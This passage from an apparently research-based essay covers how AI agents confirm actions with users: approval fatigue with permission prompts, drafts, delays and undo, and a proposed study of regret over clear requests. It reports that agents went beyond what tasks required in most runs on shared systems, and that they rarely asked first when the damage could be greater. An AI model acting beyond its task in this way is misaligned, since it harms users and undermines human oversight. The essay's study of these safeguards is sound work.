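The study's sample was small and uniform, and the students were new to agents that act for them. The study used a test email account and invented documents, so no professor's opinion of anyone was at stake. Real emails might produce stronger feelings. Nobody used a version of OpenClaw that showed the email before sending it, so we can't tell from the study how much regret a preview would have prevented, or how soon the students would have tired of it.

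### Approval by habit

People may approve frequent permission requests without reading them, so the requests can stop working as a check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before taking certain actions. Ji and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode that asks less often.

At that rate, users refuse about one request in 14. If each request takes ten seconds to read and answer, users spend nearly two and a half minutes on requests for every one they refuse. That is little time to spend saving a company's database but a lot to spend changing a file name.

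The 93% approval rate does not show how carefully people read the requests. Suppose that 7 out of 100 requests are for actions the user would reject after thinking about them. A careful user would approve the other 93. If 20 were bad instead, a less careful user who approved all 80 good requests and 13 of the bad ones would also have a 93% approval rate, despite having approved most of the bad requests.

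A developer could tell these cases apart by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any careful reader would refuse, such as one to delete a folder unrelated to the task. The share of users who approve it would measure inattention directly.

Even attentive people can miss problems. Pochampally and colleagues cite research in which non-programmers often failed to notice critical flaws in AI-written analyses of code, despite being explicitly warned that the AI makes mistakes. Similarly, many users who are asked to approve a long computer command do not understand it. They have a better chance of judging the request if it states the consequence, such as "This will delete the only copy of 4,000 photographs."

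Developers can also have agents ask only before the actions that matter most. Pochampally and colleagues suggest settings like those for phone apps, which would let a user tell an agent always to ask before sending an email, never to ask before searching files, and to ask once before creating files and remember the answer. They add that people faced with too many settings may allow everything or forbid everything.

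Ji and colleagues' results suggest keeping a human check on tasks that involve shared mechanisms, such as those controlling web traffic or alerts. Agents went beyond what these tasks required in 59.8% to 77.2% of runs, depending on the type of system, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for tasks that affected a single item, such as a file or a code branch. The agents were hardly more likely to ask when the damage could be greater, so the surrounding software may have to require approval.

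### Drafts, delays and undo

An agent can protect the user without asking a question. It can prepare a draft and leave the final step to the user, wait before acting so that the user has time to cancel, or act at once and keep a way to reverse the result. These methods differ most in what happens when the user does nothing. The draft goes no further, the delayed action goes ahead, and the completed action stands.

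| Method | If the user does nothing | Regret it could prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The action never happens | Mistakes visible in the draft, and actions without permission | Urgent tasks, and users who approve drafts without reading |
| Delay | The action happens later | Impulsive requests | Anything that can't wait, and regret that comes after the delay |
| Undo | The result stands | Regret that comes while reversal is still possible | Messages that someone has read, and copies that the user wanted gone |

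The most common request, made by 15 of the 20 students, was for better previews before actions, while 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. A draft can show people problems they would not have thought to mention when answering a question.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which three junior researchers had rewritten a question after reading an AI research assistant's answer. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final one added information, such as a time period, a technical term or a preferred way of comparing the options. The study included only conversations with rewritten questions, so the figures do not show how often this happens. But they offer some indirect evidence that people can discover what they wanted by looking at a first attempt, which would make a draft a useful substitute for several clarifying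 questions.

A delay is better suited to the messages that people in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted as soon as they sent them. Holding a message for two minutes would give these senders time to cancel it without making anyone else confirm theirs. An email "undo" button often works this way, because it has to stop the message before it leaves. Neither would help someone who regrets the message the next morning.

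For the photographs, the most useful protection is a copy that lasts for months. But a copy defeats the purpose of the request if the owner wants the pictures gone for privacy. The assistant therefore has to tell the owner that the copy exists, when it will disappear and how to delete it sooner, since otherwise it would be secretly overriding the owner's wishes.

All three methods also have drawbacks that don't show up in a count of interruptions. Someone with 30 drafts waiting still has 30 decisions to make, and may start to approve them by habit. Delays can disrupt other people's plans, and an easy undo may encourage people to be careless. None of these agent studies compared drafts, delays and undo with one another, or with asking, so choosing the best one for a particular task still depends largely on judgement.

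### Clear requests that people regret

The four benchmarks of coding, office and tool-using agents all test unclear or incomplete instructions. In each, the researchers remove information from a complete instruction and measure how close the agent comes to carrying out the original. By this measure, a good question is one that recovers the missing information.

The request to delete the photographs is missing no information that the agent would need to ask for. An agent that deleted the right folder would get full marks on a test of this kind, even if the owner deeply regretted the deletion three years later. An agent that pointed out that these were the only copies would score no higher, and it would score lower on a test that penalised unnecessary questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to interrupt a busy user only to prevent a factual failure. That rule would have excluded most warnings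 about regret, since an agent can carry out a request the user will regret without getting any fact wrong.

The OpenClaw study used clear instructions, but the regret it recorded concerned permission, and the students gave their ratings within minutes. REVOIR, which calculates whether a question is worth asking, is also designed to find out what the user means. Developers therefore know a fair amount about when a question helps an agent understand a request, but very little about when it helps a person avoid making a request they will regret.

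To find out, researchers could recruit people who already use an assistant for real tasks, such as deleting files, cancelling subscriptions, making small purchases and sending messages. They would include a request only if two independent readers agreed on exactly what it asked for, so that a clarifying question couldn't help simply by revealing what the person meant. They would exclude requests with serious or dangerous consequences.

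The assistant would then handle each request in one of five ways, chosen at random:

1. Carry it out at once.
2. Ask "Are you sure?" and follow the answer.
3. State the most important consequence that the person may have missed, and follow their decision.
4. Announce that it will act in 24 hours unless the person cancels.
5. Carry it out at once and offer a way to reverse it for 30 days.

Some requested tasks, such as sending a message, can't be undone once they're complete, so the researchers would have to compare the fifth method with the others only on tasks that can be undone.

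After a day, a month and a year, participants would say whether the assistant should have carried out the request. Those who had dropped or cancelled a request would say whether they were glad they had, because otherwise a method that prevented regret by discouraging everyone would look excellent. Participants would also say whether the assistant should have checked first, so that the researchers could distinguish delegation regret from regret about the result. The researchers would also record how long each method took.

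The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose people regret 10% of the requests that the assistant carries out at once, and a warning lowers this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 1,350 requests for each method, or 6,750 in total (15 from each of 450 people). They would actually need somewhat more, because requests from the same person tend to resemble each other and some people would drop out before the year ended.

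A second random assignment could test whether frequent questions make people less careful out of habit. Half the participants would see a question or warning only occasionally, and half would see one with most of their requests. Both groups would sometimes receive a test message about deleting a folder they had not chosen, with the deletion disabled. If the second group approved more of these, the frequent questions would be making them less careful.

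The results would also help show why people regret clear requests. If a specific warning reduced regret but "Are you sure?" did not, many people had probably been missing a fact. If the 24-hour delay worked better than the warning, impulse would be the more likely cause. If regret appeared mainly in the one-year survey, none of the five methods would have given people enough time, and an assistant would have to keep a copy for much longer than 30 days.
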